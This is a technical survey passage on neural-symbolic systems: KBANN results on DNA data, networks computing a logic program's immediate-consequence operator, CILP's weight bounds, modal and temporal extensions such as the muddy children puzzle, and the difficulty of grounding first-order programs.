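They concluded from these results that the theory could have been up to 30% more incorrect and still have helped. That figure is too high for missing rules, where the limit was about 10%. Only 13 of the 14 rules could be deleted, so 10% is little more than one rule. The random rules were also a mild test, because a rule with four random conditions, the average number, matches about one sequence in 256 and so rarely fires. A wrong rule that an expert found plausible would probably match more often and could do more harm.

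Towell and Shavlik concluded that rule writers should include anything that might be useful but leave out anything that is definitely false. Training can reduce the weight of an unnecessary antecedent but cannot add the unit that a missing rule needs. Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, likewise wrote that compiled networks are good at deleting irrelevant information but work less well when the theory is incomplete.

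Both DNA theories erred by being too strict, which is the kind of error KBANN handles best. Towell and Shavlik explain that neither they nor Noordewier knew this about KBANN when he wrote the rules. But the two main tests still give little indication of how KBANN would do with rules that are too permissive. The researchers wanted to repeat almost all their experiments on an artificial problem whose correct theory is known.

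### Later results on the same problems

Noordewier later assembled a larger promoter dataset, with 234 promoters and 4,921 negative examples. The negatives are overlapping windows from a single stretch of viral DNA. The University of Wisconsin reports that KBANN classified 97.69% of this set correctly and that TopGen, which adds hidden units, reached 97.98%. However, a program that always answered "no promoter" would score 95.5%.

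The methods differ more clearly on a smaller version of the dataset, which has 936 sequences and three negatives for every promoter. KBANN made 59 errors, TopGen made 49, and TopGen's successor, REGENT, made 39. ADDEMUP, which combines several different networks into an ensemble, made 28. The compiled rules were still a useful starting point, but searching for better structures and combining networks removed more than half of KBANN's errors.

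The splice-junction data are still used in the CC18 benchmark suite of OpenML, an online platform for sharing datasets and machine-learning results. There, general-purpose classifiers learn from the labeled sequences without Noordewier's rules.

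## Networks that carry out one inference step of a logic program

KBANN's network works through a whole chain of rules in one pass, so it needs a level of units for every level of rules and cannot handle a conclusion that depends on itself. Another design computes a single inference step and feeds the conclusions back in as new inputs. Three layers of units are enough for chains of any length, and for a large class of rule sets, repeating the step always leads to a single stable answer.

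### What a program concludes in one step

A logic program is a set of rules, each with one conclusion and any number of antecedents, which may be negated. A rule without antecedents is a fact. This program has one fact, p, and two rules for r:

- p
- r ← p, not q
- r ← not p, q

The rules for r make it true when exactly one of p and q is true. An interpretation assigns true or false to every statement in the program, and we can write it as the set of statements it makes true. For example, the empty set ∅ makes p, q and r all false, and {p, r} makes only q false.

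The immediate-consequence operator, T_P, takes an interpretation I and returns all the conclusions that follow from it in one step under program P. A statement is in T_P(I) if P has a rule that concludes it and whose antecedents all hold in I. For example, T_P({p, q}) = {p}. The result always includes p because p is a fact. It excludes r because neither rule for r applies, and q because no rule concludes q.

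An interpretation is a model of the program if it makes the conclusion of each rule true whenever the rule's antecedents hold. {p, q} is a model, although nothing in the program justifies q. In a supported model, each true statement must also have a rule that justifies it. The supported models are the fixed points of T_P, the interpretations I for which T_P(I) = I. This program has only one supported model, {p, r}.

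### The threshold network

In 1994, Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke showed how to build a network that computes T_P. *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*, by Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda, restates the construction. The network uses threshold units, each of which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches its threshold and 0 otherwise.

1. Give every statement one input unit and one output unit, each with a threshold of ½.
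2. Give every rule a hidden unit, and link it to the output unit of the rule's conclusion with a weight of 1.
3. Link the input unit of each antecedent to the hidden unit, with a weight of 1 if the antecedent is positive and −1 if it is negated.
4. Set the hidden unit's threshold to l − ½, where l is the number of positive antecedents.

A hidden unit receives a sum of l when all its rule's antecedents hold and at most l − 1 when any fails. This is KBANN's formula with w = 1. Such a small weight is enough because threshold units output exactly 0 or 1, so no small errors build up.

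The example program needs three hidden units:

| Rule | Weight from p | Weight from q | Threshold | Linked to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | −½ | p |
| r ← p, not q | 1 | −1 | ½ | r |
| r ← not p, q | −1 | 1 | ½ | r |

The unit for the fact p receives no input, but it is always on because its threshold is negative. The output unit for q has no incoming links and is always off.

Linking each output unit back to the input unit for the same statement, with a weight of 1, turns this into a recurrent network that applies T_P again and again. Starting from the empty interpretation, it behaves as follows:

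| Pass | Input | Hidden units that turn on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | p | {p} |
| 2 | {p} | p; r ← p, not q | {p, r} |
| 3 | {p, r} | p; r ← p, not q | {p, r} |

The network reaches the supported model after two passes and stays there. It would also reach the model from an incorrect starting state such as {p, q}, going first to {p} and then to {p, r}.

Hitzler and colleagues prove that the hidden layer is necessary even for programs without negation, for the same reason that KBANN gives alternative rules separate units.

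One application of T_P takes two steps, from input to hidden layer and from hidden layer to output, however large the program is. The number of applications needed depends on how the rules connect. Hitzler and colleagues compare a single chain of n statements, each following from the one before it, with a program made of many separate two-statement chains. The long chain needs a number of applications proportional to n, so the network is no faster than an ordinary sequential program. The separate chains finish in five steps because the network processes them in parallel.

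### When the network settles

*The Core Method* (Bader and Hölldobler, 2006) summarizes two main results that Hölldobler and Kalinke proved. First, for every propositional logic program, there is a three-layer network that computes its T_P. Second, if the program is acyclic, the recurrent version of this network converges to the unique fixed point of T_P from any starting interpretation.

A program is acyclic if every statement can have a numerical level such that the conclusion of each rule has a higher level than all its antecedents. In the example, p and q can be at level 1 and r at level 2. Statements at level 1 cannot have rules with antecedents, so they have their final values after one pass, whatever the starting point. Statements at level 2 depend only on level 1, so they are final after two passes, and the same reasoning applies to each higher level. A program with k levels therefore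 settles within k passes.

The published proof uses Banach's contraction mapping theorem to reach the same conclusion. The theorem says that, in a space with no gaps, repeatedly applying a function leads to a single fixed point if each application brings any two points closer by at least a fixed factor. Bader and Hölldobler define the distance between two different interpretations as 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the lowest level at which they disagree. Each application of T_P raises that level by at least one and so at least halves the distance. Hitzler and colleagues add a converse, that if the network reaches the same state from every start, T_P is a contraction under some measure of distance.

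Programs with cycles may behave differently:

| Program | Fixed points | Example of what the network does |
|---|---|---|
| p ← not p | none | ∅, {p}, ∅, {p}, … |
| p ← not q; q ← not p | {p} and {q} | ∅, {p, q}, ∅, {p, q}, … |
| p ← q; q ← p | ∅ and {p, q} | {p}, {q}, {p}, {q}, … |
| p; p ← p | {p} | settles on {p} from any start |

The program "p ← not p" has no supported model, so its network never settles. The next two programs have two supported models each, but their networks can still fail to reach either one because all the units update at once. If the units for "p ← not q" and "q ← not p" updated one at a time, the network would settle on {p} or {q}, depending on which unit updated first. In the third program's model {p, q}, each statement is true only because the other one is, so being supported is a weak condition. The last program has a cycle but its network always settles, so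 being acyclic is sufficient for settling but not necessary.

### How CILP makes the network trainable

Backpropagation needs a smooth curve, so it cannot train threshold units. Garcez and Zaverucha (1999), in *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system*, presented CILP, which keeps the three layers and the feedback links but replaces the thresholds with a smooth curve, the bipolar sigmoid:

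h(x) = 2 / (1 + e^(−βx)) − 1

The curve runs from −1 to 1, and β, usually 1, sets its steepness. An activation of at least Amin counts as true, and one of −Amin or less counts as false, where Amin is a number between 0 and 1. Links from positive antecedents and links from hidden units to conclusions have weight W, while links from negated antecedents have weight −W.

The translation is correct if every unit that receives clearly true or clearly false inputs gives a clearly true or clearly false output. This requirement determines how large Amin and W must be.

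Consider a hidden unit for a rule with k antecedents. The hardest case in which it must turn on is when every antecedent is only just satisfied, which gives a weighted sum of kW·Amin. The hardest case in which it must stay off is when k − 1 antecedents are fully satisfied and one only just fails, which gives a sum of (k − 1 − Amin)W. CILP puts the threshold halfway between the two:

θ = (1 + Amin)(k − 1)W / 2

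Each of the two sums then differs from the threshold by

W[(k + 1)Amin − (k − 1)] / 2

This margin must be positive, so

Amin > (k − 1) / (k + 1)

The margin must also be large enough for the unit's own activation to reach Amin. Solving h(x) ≥ Amin for x gives x ≥ (1/β) ln[(1 + Amin) / (1 − Amin)]. Putting the margin in place of x gives

W ≥ (2/β) · [ln(1 + Amin) − ln(1 − Amin)] / [k(Amin − 1) + Amin + 1]

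The calculation for an output unit mirrors the one for a hidden unit. If μ rules share a conclusion, the hardest true case has one hidden unit just on and the rest fully off, and the hardest false case has all of them just off. The threshold halfway between these cases is (1 + Amin)(1 − μ)W / 2, and the margin is the same as before with μ in place of k. One pair of values therefore works for the whole network if k in both bounds is the largest number of antecedents in any rule or the largest number of rules for any conclusion, whichever is greater.

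França and colleagues give the same formula for W, and the bound on Amin keeps the formula's denominator positive. They also give the same two thresholds, but print them as biases to be added to the weighted sum, whereas the network must subtract them for the rules to work.

### A rule with five antecedents

The rule "A ← B, C, D, E, not F" has five antecedents. If no rule in the program has more than five antecedents and no conclusion has more than five rules, Amin must be greater than 4/6, or about 0.67. With Amin = 0.8 and β = 1, W must be at least 5.49. Choosing W = 5.5 gives the hidden unit a threshold of 1.8 × 4 × 5.5 / 2 = 19.8.

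| Situation | Weighted sum | Net input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five antecedents only just satisfied | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.80 |
| Four fully satisfied, one only just fails | 17.6 | −2.2 | −0.80 |
| All five fully satisfied | 27.5 | 7.7 | 0.999 |

With its usual weight, KBANN failed on a rule that had five true conclusions as antecedents. Bader and Hölldobler point out that CILP removes this restriction, so a rule can have any number of antecedents and a conclusion can have any number of rules.

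CILP sets its threshold halfway between the worst cases that can occur, whereas KBANN sets it halfway between the ideal ones. On KBANN's scale, this allows each of n antecedents an error of almost 1/(n + 1) instead of 1/(2n). CILP also calculates the weight W from the program so that the error stays within that limit. Every output is therefore at least as definite as the inputs had to be, so errors do not build up, however many times the network feeds its conclusions back.

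The required weight grows slowly. The next table gives the smallest W that satisfies the bound for any choice of Amin, with β = 1.

| Most antecedents per rule or rules per conclusion | Amin must exceed | Smallest W |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 3.11 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 4.18 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 4.99 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 7.65 |

CILP's activations span a range of 2 instead of 1, so a weight of 5.5 has the same effect as a weight of 11 in KBANN. When all five antecedents in the example are fully satisfied, the hidden unit is almost saturated, and backpropagation multiplies an error by only about 0.005 when passing it back through one of the rule's links, compared with 0.42 in KBANN at w = 4. França and colleagues noted that CILP's initial weights could be too large for proper training, and in the successor system, CILP++, they scaled down all weights and biases before training. That makes learning easier,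 but the activations may then fall short of Amin, so the proof no longer guarantees the right answers.

### Training and test results

Before training, CILP adds near-zero links and, optionally, extra hidden units, much as KBANN does. Training does not use the feedback links, whose weights stay at 1. Training on examples therefore revises a single inference step, which the network applies repeatedly only when it draws inferences.

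The proof covers the network as compiled, before any further training. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, call this kind of translation "strong encoding" and acknowledge that further training may erase the inserted knowledge, with no mathematical guarantee that even useful rules will survive.

Garcez and Zaverucha had tested CILP on DNA data, and França and colleagues repeated the promoter test when they developed CILP++. With leave-one-out testing, CILP classified 92.48% of the sequences correctly, or about eight errors in 106, and CILP++ classified 92.41% correctly. KBANN had made only four errors, but with averaged networks and lenient scoring, so the comparison does not show that CILP is worse. It also provides no evidence that a provably correct translation improves accuracy after training. Reproducing the promoter rules exactly had limited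 value because the rules were far too strict.

d'Avila Garcez, Zaverucha and da Silva, in *Applying the Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming System to Power System*, used CILP to diagnose faults in a simplified power plant. The plant had two generators, two transformers and two transmission lines. Each line had six alarms and each transformer had three. The rules linked faults to their usual alarms. For example, three alarms on line 1 (an open circuit breaker, too much current in a phase line and a nearby fault) together indicate a short circuit between phases close to the plant.

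Real alarms sometimes fail, so the researchers tested the network on 92 single-fault and 70 multiple-fault patterns, each missing one expected alarm. The network diagnosed 97% of them correctly, or all but about five. Its training error also fell faster than an ordinary network's over the first 50 iterations. The researchers called these results preliminary. They gave no accuracy figure for the ordinary network, so the experiment shows that the rules sped up learning but not that they improved the final diagnoses. They also left extracting rules from the trained network for later work.

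This version of CILP still used KBANN's formula for the thresholds. It also covered programs with a second, explicit kind of negation. Others extended the threshold construction to further logics, including three-valued and modal ones.

### Learning T_P from examples

Some recent systems instead start without rules, train a network to compute T_P, and then read a program off its weights. The training data are pairs of interpretations (I, J), and the task is to find a program P for which T_P(I) = J for every pair. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, NeurRL.

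NeurRL represents all the rules for one conclusion as a matrix with a row for each rule and a column for each possible antecedent. The entries in a row add up to 1. The road rules "wet ← rain" and "wet ← snow, thaw" could have this matrix:

| Rule | rain | snow | thaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet ← rain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| wet ← snow, thaw | 0 | ½ | ½ |

To apply the rules, one multiplies the matrix by a column of ones and zeros that marks which antecedents are true. A rule fires if its row gives 1. On a night with snow but no thaw, the rows give 0 and ½, so neither rule fires. With snow and a thaw, the second row gives 1 and the road is wet. Every row can have the same threshold because each rule divides a total weight of 1 among its antecedents. The rules in this scheme have no negated antecedents.

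A hard threshold would again block backpropagation. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) describes how the rule network avoids this. Each layer subtracts a fixed bias d from the row's sum, replaces negative results with 0 and divides by 1 − d. With d = 0.5, the snow-and-thaw rule still gives 0 when one antecedent is missing and 1 when both hold. A rule with three equally weighted antecedents gives 0.33 when one is missing, so the network can treat a rule as partly satisfied. The network combines the rules with a smooth version of "or", 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…, where each x is one rule's output.

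The network may have several such layers. After training, the program multiplies their matrices and turns each row of the product into a rule, keeping the antecedents whose entries exceed a cut-off.

NeurRL applies this to time series and images without labels for what their parts represent. It cuts each series into short overlapping pieces, groups similar pieces into patterns, and uses statements such as "this piece has pattern 1" and "this piece is in region 0" as possible antecedents. It trains the grouping and the rules together, so classification errors also change the patterns. γILP, the system in the later paper, learns rules whose variables stand for images. When the data lack names for the relations between objects, γILP puts placeholders in its rules, and a language model later names the placeholders based on the images they apply to.

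These matrices are easier to read than the weights of a trained CILP network, but a rule extracted from a row may not match the network exactly. Suppose a row has entries of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the cut-off is 0.35. The extracted rule would keep only the first antecedent and fire whenever it was true. A single-layer network with d = 0.5 would output 0 for that row unless at least one other antecedent was also true. NeurRL evaluates its rules by precision and recall, which measure how well the rules fit the labeled data, not how closely they follow the network.

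## Networks for default, modal and temporal logic

Ordinary rules can express that a statement holds, but not who knows it or when it holds, and they treat missing information as a "no". For example, a school bus may cross railway tracks unless a train is coming, but negation as failure makes "not train" true even when nobody has looked. If Anna has read an email calling off a meeting and Ben has not, she knows something he doesn't. A parking ticket that is valid at noon may not be valid at two o'clock. A program could have separate statements for Anna and Ben, or for noon and two o'clock, but ordinary rules offer no general way to connect them. In *Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Reasoning*, d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay (2009) extended CILP to all three cases.

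### Exceptions and two kinds of negation

The bus example comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. The solution is to add a second, explicit negation, written ¬. "Not train" still means that the program cannot derive "train", while "¬train" means it can derive that no train is coming. The safe rule is "cross ← ¬train", which applies only once somebody has reported that the track is clear. If the train reports are known to be complete, adding the rule "¬train ← not train" restores the old convention.

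Programs with both negations are called extended programs, and their meaning is given by answer sets, which Gelfond and Lifschitz defined. To test whether a set S is an answer set, first delete every rule that has a condition "not L" for some L in S. Then delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. S is an answer set if it is exactly the smallest set of conclusions that the simplified rules produce. Take this program:

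- r ← not p
- ¬q ← r

For S = {r, ¬q}, the first rule becomes the fact r, and ¬q follows from r, so S is an answer set. In this program, r is true, q is false and p is unknown.

To handle programs with classical negation, CILP renames ¬q as a new statement, q′, and otherwise compiles the program as before. If the program is well behaved, the network settles on its only answer set from any starting point. With the cyclic program "p ← q; q ← p", however, the network can settle on {p, q}, although the only answer set is empty.

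After the renaming, the network does not encode that q and q′ are opposites. Given the fact a and the rules "b ← a" and "¬b ← a", it activates both b and ¬b. Under Gelfond and Lifschitz's definition, everything follows from such a contradiction. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues prefer to stop the contradiction from spreading and treat it as a sign that the network needs more training.

### Priorities as inhibiting weights

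Some contradictions arise because one rule should override another. Suppose a detective has both fingerprints and an alibi to consider, and regards fingerprints as the stronger evidence:

- guilty ← fingerprints
- ¬guilty ← alibi

One could give the fingerprint rule priority by adding "not fingerprints" to the second rule, or by using a negative weight from the fingerprint rule's hidden unit to the output unit for "¬guilty". The next table uses a weight of 6 from the alibi rule, a weight of −6 from the fingerprint rule and a threshold of 5, and assumes that the hidden units are fully on (1) or off (−1).

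| Evidence | Net input to "¬guilty" | "¬guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Alibi only | 6 + 6 − 5 = 7 | on |
| Both | 6 − 6 − 5 = −5 | off |
| Fingerprints only | −6 − 6 − 5 = −17 | off |
| Neither | −6 + 6 − 5 = −5 | off |

d'Avila Garcez and colleagues calculate that, when an activation of 0.8 counts as true, any inhibiting weight between about −4 and −7.6 works here. A weaker one might fail to block the alibi. With a stronger one, the mere absence of fingerprints could turn on "¬guilty" without an alibi, because a unit that is off sends −1 rather than 0.

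These priorities apply only between rules with opposite conclusions, and anything they express could also be written with extra "not" conditions. They do, however, give a meaning to negative weights between hidden and output units, which the basic CILP translation never produces.

### Penalties and energy

In the early 1990s, Gadi Pinkas, at Washington University in St. Louis, handled conflicting rules differently, using symmetric networks, such as Hopfield networks, in which each link has the same weight in both directions. Every state of such a network has a number called its energy, and units switch on or off in ways that lower it. *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks* (Pinkas, 1991) introduced penalty logic, which assigns a penalty for violating each formula. The models are the interpretations with the lowest total penalty, and the network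 represents this total as its energy.

The detective's rules can have these penalties:

- if fingerprints, then guilty (penalty 2)
- if alibi, then not guilty (penalty 1)

Let F, A and G be 1 if there are fingerprints, if there is an alibi and if the suspect is guilty, and 0 otherwise. The energy is

E = 2F(1 − G) + AG

The evidence fixes F and A, and the network chooses G.

| Evidence | Energy if not guilty | Energy if guilty | Conclusion |
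|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints only | 2 | 0 | guilty |
| Alibi only | 0 | 1 | not guilty |
| Both | 2 | 1 | guilty |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | undecided |

Multiplying out gives E = 2F − 2FG + AG. The link between F and G therefore has weight 2, the link between A and G has weight −1, and the unit for G turns on when 2F − A is positive. Adding fingerprints to an alibi reverses the conclusion. This cannot happen in classical logic, where new facts never remove old conclusions. A single unit here stands for both "guilty" and "¬guilty", so they cannot conflict, whereas CILP has a separate unit for each and needs an extra link to keep them from both being on.

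Longer rules are harder to represent because an ordinary link connects only two units. "If fingerprints and a motive, then guilty" has the penalty term FM(1 − G), which includes the three-unit product FMG. Pinkas showed in *Symmetric Neural Nets and Propositional Logic* that extra hidden units can replace such products. For example, −FMG equals the minimum of h(2 − F − M − G) over h = 0 and h = 1, where h is a hidden unit, and no term in this expression multiplies more than two units. *Logical Boltzmann Machines* (2021) argues that these networks can be complicated to construct and inefficient to train.

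A symmetric network may also stop at a state that no single change improves but that is not the overall minimum, and such a state might not be a model. *Representing and Learning Propositional Logic in Symmetric Connectionist Networks* (Pinkas, 1993) reported very good average performance on large, randomly generated satisfiability problems, where the task is to find an interpretation that makes a formula true.

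d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that every Hopfield network corresponds to some set of penalty formulas, whatever its weights. Training can change the formulas but cannot break the correspondence, whereas CILP's guarantee covers only the network as compiled. Antić (2024), in *Neural Logic Programs and Neural Nets*, proves a similar result for networks of threshold units by turning each unit into one rule. But these rules keep the units' weights and thresholds, so they are no easier to read than the network.

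### One network per possible world

Modal logic adds the operators □, "necessarily", and ◇, "possibly". It defines them using possible worlds, which are alternative ways things could be, and a relation that specifies which worlds are possible from each world. □A is true in a world if A is true in every world possible from it, and ◇A is true if A is true in at least one of them.

d'Avila Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay, in *A Connectionist Inductive Learning System for Modal Logic Programming*, build one CILP network for each world. They treat □A and ◇A as ordinary statements when compiling each world's rules, then connect the networks with four kinds of links:

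| From | To | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| □A | A | turns on A in every world possible from this one |
| A | □A | an AND unit turns on □A if A is on in all those worlds |
| ◇A | A | turns on A in one of those worlds, chosen in advance |
| A | ◇A | an OR unit turns on ◇A if A is on in any of those worlds |

Suppose a road crew considers two forecasts for tonight, and only the first includes snow. Tonight's world has two rules, "warning ← ◇snow" and "□salted ← warning". Snow in the first forecast turns on ◇snow in tonight's network, which turns on "warning" and then □salted. This makes "salted" true in both forecasts.

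The AND and OR units differ only in their thresholds. If m worlds feed a unit and an activation of at least Amin counts as true, the threshold must lie between −m·Amin and Amin − (m − 1) for OR, and between m − 1 − Amin and m·Amin for AND. With two forecasts and Amin = 0.6, thresholds of −0.8 for OR and 0.8 for AND work. The published formulas use the total number of worlds instead of m, which can give wrong answers. In the published example, an OR unit with one incoming link has a threshold of −1.6, so it is on even when its input is −1.

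d'Avila Garcez and colleagues prove that the connected networks compute a modal version of T_P. The result can depend on which world was chosen for each ◇A. The links between □A and A also form a loop, so if both start on, they can keep each other on without a rule to justify them. Starting with everything off avoids this.

The connected networks are equivalent to one large CILP network in which each unit's label includes its world. The method therefore provides a systematic way to connect statements about different worlds, but the networks cannot compute anything that a large enough propositional network could not. In this system, called connectionist modal logic (CML), the user specifies which worlds are possible from which. In *Modal Logical Neural Networks* (Sulc, 2025), a neural network can learn this relation instead.

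### The muddy children

The researchers' main example is a puzzle about knowledge. Some children have been playing in a garden, and each can see whether the others have muddy faces but cannot see her own face. A caretaker announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child knows that she herself is muddy. The children reason perfectly, and they all answer truthfully and simultaneously.

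With three children, each child has her own network. Child 1's network has four rules for concluding that she is muddy:

1. She knows that at least one child is muddy and that children 2 and 3 are clean.
2. She knows that at least two are muddy and that child 2 is clean.
3. She knows that at least two are muddy and that child 3 is clean.
4. She knows that all three are muddy.

The networks for the other two children have matching rules. Links between the networks represent what the children see. If "child 1 is muddy" is on in her own network, it turns on "knows that child 1 is muddy" in the other two.

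Suppose children 1 and 2 are muddy.

| Round | Known to all | Child 1 | Child 2 | Child 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least one is muddy | sees one muddy face; no rule fires | sees one muddy face; no rule fires | sees two muddy faces; no rule fires |
| 2 | at least two are muddy | rule 3 fires: "yes" | matching rule fires: "yes" | no rule fires |

When everyone answers "no" in round 1, the children learn that at least two of them are muddy, since a single muddy child would have seen only clean faces and answered "yes". The modal network does not infer this, so someone has to update its inputs between rounds.

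### Adding time

Temporal logic can supply the missing step. Its formula ○A is true now if A will be true at the next time point. In *Reasoning about Time and Knowledge in Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb give each child a separate copy of her network for each round. A link from ○A in one copy turns on A in the next, and another link runs back from A to ○A. The operator "always" works like □, with the later time points as the possible worlds, so its unit connects to A in every later copy.

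For the puzzle, they add two rules for each child. If no child knows in round 1 that she is muddy, then in round 2 each child knows that at least two are muddy. If no child knows in round 2 that she is muddy, then in round 3 each child knows that all three are muddy. In the example, two children answer "yes" in round 2, so the second rule does not fire and child 3 never wrongly concludes that she is muddy.

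The complete network solves the puzzle, but people did the hardest part when they wrote its rules. The rules already include the inference that if everyone stays silent, at least two children are muddy, so the network applies it without having to reason about what another child would have said.

Separate copies of the network keep time steps distinct from the repeated passes that CILP uses to work through chains of rules at a single moment. Recurrent links could replace the copies if each pass counted as one time step instead. The output for ○A would then feed the input for A, and a statement that feeds itself would stay active from then on.

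### Degrees of truth

Many-valued logics allow truth values between true and false. In one of them, Łukasiewicz logic, "A and B" has the value max(0, A + B − 1), so if A and B are each 0.8 true, "A and B" is 0.6 true. A unit computes this exactly if it adds A and B with weights of 1, subtracts 1, and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

### Tests and costs

The proofs for the modal and temporal networks cover the translation of rules into networks, before training. To test learning, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues trained networks with and without one compiled rule to decide whether a child knows that she is muddy. Each experiment used eightfold cross-validation on 32 examples.

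| Experiment | No rule | One rule |
|---|---|---|
| Modal | 84.37% (27 of 32) | 93.75% (30 of 32) |
| Temporal | 81.25% (26 of 32) | 87.5% (28 of 32) |

The rule improved the results by only three examples in the modal experiment and two in the temporal one. The 32 temporal examples were all the possible combinations of five true-or-false inputs. Training changed the weights inside individual networks but not the links between them, so the experiments did not test whether a system can learn modal or temporal relationships. The researchers left extracting rules from the trained ensembles for later work, so nobody had yet completed the full cycle of compiling, training and extracting for these logics.

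Three children and three rounds need nine networks, and ten of each need 100. The number of rules grows even faster, because every combination of clean faces needs its own rule. By the same pattern, each child in a group of n needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules. That is 512 for a group of ten, so the 100 networks would need 51,200 rule units. KBANN's "at least N" units could greatly reduce this number by counting the clean faces, but they would not help with infinitely many worlds or time points, which would need infinitely many copies.

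d'Avila Garcez and Lamb planned to apply the temporal system to a large real-world case next. The later book still calls for more extensive experiments, although it mentions applications to concurrent programming and analogical reasoning.

The stated aim of this research is a single framework that can translate many logics into simple networks and train them with standard methods. In *A Connectionist Model for Constructive Modal Reasoning*, for example, Garcez, Lamb and Gabbay (2005) use the same kind of ensemble for intuitionistic modal logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. They acknowledge that they still have to make the model efficient in practice and balance the number of networks against computing time, but they find it encouraging that one design can handle so many kinds of reasoning.

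## The limit to propositional rules and attempts to compile first-order programs

In the networks described so far, each unit stands for a statement about one particular thing. "Wet" is about one road and "child 1 is muddy" is about one child, so a rule about child 1 has to be written again for child 2. Smolensky (1988) proposed neural networks as models of human thought in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, a comment published with that article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, John McCarthy (1987) wrote that the networks he had seen suffered from the "unary or even propositional fixation of 1950s pattern recognition".

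A unary predicate describes a property of one object, such as containing a stove. McCarthy's example was a network that classified rooms by such properties. To learn that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, it would have to represent a relation among three rooms, but it had inputs for only one. McCarthy thought one might have to replace it with an entirely different network. It lacked what he called elaboration tolerance, the ability of a representation to take in additional phenomena. His second example was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud by adjusting 20,000 weights. An English speaker who hears that Q stands for a "ch" sound in Chinese names can use the fact at once, clearly without resetting thousands of connections.

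Smolensky conceded that these remarks seemed "to be on target". Researchers gave each network barely enough representational power for its task, and if the task grew even a little, they had to scrap the network. But he denied that networks could represent only properties. A unit can stand for a combination of a role and the thing that fills it, an idea behind his work on tensor products. To recognize pantries, one would train a network on descriptions of groups of rooms, including how the rooms are related. As for the Chinese names, he suggested that a separate network for consciously followed rules would store the new rule. He did not know whether such a network could learn a rule from hearing it once.

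His answer about the rooms specifies the inputs, but it still requires a new network. It also does not address how learning would transfer between inputs. If one unit represents "room 3 adjoins room 7" and another represents "room 4 adjoins room 8", what an ordinary network learns about the first pair does not carry over to the second.

### Grounding and its cost

In logic, a single rule can cover every house:

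- pantry(X) ← adjoins(X, Y), kitchen(Y), adjoins(X, Z), dining_room(Z)

X, Y and Z are variables, which stand for any object. Replacing every variable with a particular object gives a ground instance of the rule, such as "room 5 is a pantry if it adjoins room 2, room 2 is a kitchen, room 5 adjoins room 9, and room 9 is a dining room". The Herbrand base is the set of all variable-free atomic statements formed from the program's predicates and objects. Once a program is grounded, each of its statements is either true or false, and KBANN or CILP could compile the program.

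The difficulty is the number of instances. With ten rooms, the pantry rule has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ground instances, and the Herbrand base has 130 statements: 100 about which rooms adjoin and 30 about what kind of room each one is. With 1,000 rooms, the Herbrand base has 1,003,000 statements and the rule has a billion instances, so CILP would need a billion hidden units and about five billion links for this one rule.

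Most of these instances are useless. In a building with one kitchen and one dining room, only 1,000 of the billion could ever fire. But which ones depends on the building, so a network trimmed for one building would be wrong for the next.

Training adds another problem. Each instance has its own weights, so an example that corrects the rule for rooms 2, 5 and 9 leaves the other instances as they were. (Graph networks avoid this by sharing weights across objects.)

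Grounding fails completely when the objects never run out. Bader and Hölldobler illustrate this with a program for even and odd numbers:

- even(0)
- even(s(X)) ← odd(X)
- odd(X) ← not even(X)

Here s(X) is the successor of X, so s(0) is 1 and s(s(0)) is 2. The Herbrand base contains even(0), odd(0), even(1), odd(1) and so on forever, so no finite network can have a unit for each atom.

### One number for infinitely many statements

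The way around this is to store a whole interpretation in the activation of one unit. Each statement gets a different level, which is a whole number:

| Statement | even(0) | odd(0) | even(1) | odd(1) | even(2) | odd(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The statement even(n) has level 2n + 1, and odd(n) has level 2n + 2. The code for an interpretation is the sum of b^(−level) over all the statements it makes true, where b is a fixed base. Written in base b, the code is a fraction whose digit in each place is 1 if the statement at that level is true and 0 if it is false.

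The base must be greater than 2. In base 2, 0.0111… equals 0.1, so an interpretation with everything true except even(0) would have the same code as one with only even(0) true. Bader and Hölldobler use b = 4.

In the intended model, the true statements are even(0), odd(1), even(2), odd(3) and so on, at levels 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 12 and so on. In base 4 the code is 0.100110011001…, and since the block 1001 repeats every four places, its value is

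(4⁻¹ + 4⁻⁴) / (1 − 4⁻⁴) = 65/255 ≈ 0.2549

T_P now becomes a function from numbers to numbers: decode the number into an interpretation, apply T_P, and encode the result. Starting from the empty interpretation, whose code is 0, repeated application gives these codes:

| Pass | True statements | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | even(0); odd(n) for every n | 0.3167 |
| 2 | even(n) for every n; odd(n) from 1 up | 0.2708 |
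| 3 | even(0); even(n) from 2 up | 0.2510 |
| 4 | even(0), odd(1) | 0.2539 |
| 5 | even(0), even(2); odd(n) from 1 up | 0.2551 |
| Limit | the intended model | 0.2549 |

Each pass settles one more level. After the fourth, for example, the first four statements have their correct values, but even(2) is still false.

### Why a suitable network exists

Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr proved in 1999 that a network with one hidden layer can approximate this function as closely as desired. The proof applies to acyclic programs, in which the conclusion of every ground instance has a higher level than its antecedents. The even/odd program is acyclic because even(n + 1) is one level above odd(n), which is one level above even(n).

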